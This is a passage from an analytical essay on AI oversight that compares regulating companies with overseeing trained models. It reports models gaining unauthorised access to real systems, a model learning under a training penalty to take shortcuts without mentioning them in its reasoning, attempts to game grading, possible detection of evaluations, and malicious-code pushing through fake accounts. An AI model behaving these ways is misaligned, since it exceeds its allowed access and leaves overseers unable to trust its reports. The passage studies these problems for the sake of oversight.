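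METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own conclusions depended on that material. This helps readers tell a gap in the evidence from an absence of problems. Carlucci and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a developer publishes summary figures and gives an auditor the full data in confidence. The auditor would still need a way to check whether the data were complete.

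An episode from August shows that a developer's search of its own records can miss an incident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, the company found transcripts that its search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

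Anthropic describes an honest oversight, and its decision to report the fourth incident supports that account. But until August, outsiders would have known of only three incidents, whether the company had overlooked the fourth or hidden it. Preparing for an outside review helped the company correct the error before the reviewers had read the transcripts.

### Comparing a company with a trained model

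In October 2026, Google reported a case in which a model's feedback became less informative under pressure from training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check how a model reached its result. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that the shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

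Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a penalty depends on what the model writes about a shortcut, the model's score can improve if it stops taking the shortcut or if it takes the shortcut without writing about it. Training can favour either outcome, and neither requires the model to plan.

In control-loop terms, the penalty was a control action and the written reasoning was feedback. Google intended the penalty to change the model's behaviour, but it also changed the information Google used to observe that behaviour. A regulator could make the same mistake by fining companies for each accident they report. The number of reports would fall, but this might be partly because some companies had stopped reporting. Similarly, in the previous section's inspection example, violations found per inspection halved while every company continued to violate the rule.

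The comparison is therefore useful for predicting what may happen to a measure when somebody is judged on it, but much less useful for explaining why. A strategic company, as defined earlier, acts on what it expects its regulator to do. Google's result does not show that the model expected anything or intended to hide anything. The Sewol's third mate, who followed a procedure she believed was official, may be a closer human parallel than the first mate, who set out to pass the check.

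The result is also limited as evidence because it came from an accident in one training run, not an experiment designed to measure this effect. In separate tests that tempted Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage safety monitoring, it did not, although in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. A model that leaves shortcuts out of its reasoning will not necessarily interfere with its overseers in other ways.

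Companies and models also differ in what an investigator can learn about them and do to them:

- **Interests.** A company's main interests are usually known. An analyst can estimate what a ferry owner gains from extra cargo and predict when a fine would outweigh it. A model's goals, if it has any that last from one task to the next, are uncertain, so there is no comparable sum to calculate.
- **Testimony.** Investigators of the Sewol and the 737 MAX had witnesses and internal messages. Someone can question a model too, but training also shaped its answers. Barrett and colleagues mention another source of evidence, which is to study a model's internal workings during development.
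- **Liability.** A court can fine a company or jail its managers. It cannot fine a model, so a legal penalty has to fall on the developer or another company.
- **Repetition.** A developer can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. Nobody could send the Sewol's crew out again with a different inspector to see what they would do.

Repeated tests do not always settle the matter, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations and says that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively in its tests than other models. Newer models behaved better, but the article reports that Anthropic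 and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models detected that they were being evaluated.

The remedies also differ. A regulator that wants honest reports can try to change a company's incentives, but the company's owners and customers influence them too. A developer has more direct control over what it rewards in training. Google says it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and gives the accident as an example of why. This removes one source of pressure on the reasoning, which serves as feedback to the developer, but does not guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

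A regulator may have to deal with both problems at once. If a developer had seen only that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, it could have honestly reported an improvement and still left the regulator with a wrong process model. To count the unmentioned shortcuts, Google must have had evidence of what the model did as well as what it wrote. A regulator would need access to that evidence, or the ability to run its own tests, because even an honest developer can't correct an error it hasn't noticed.
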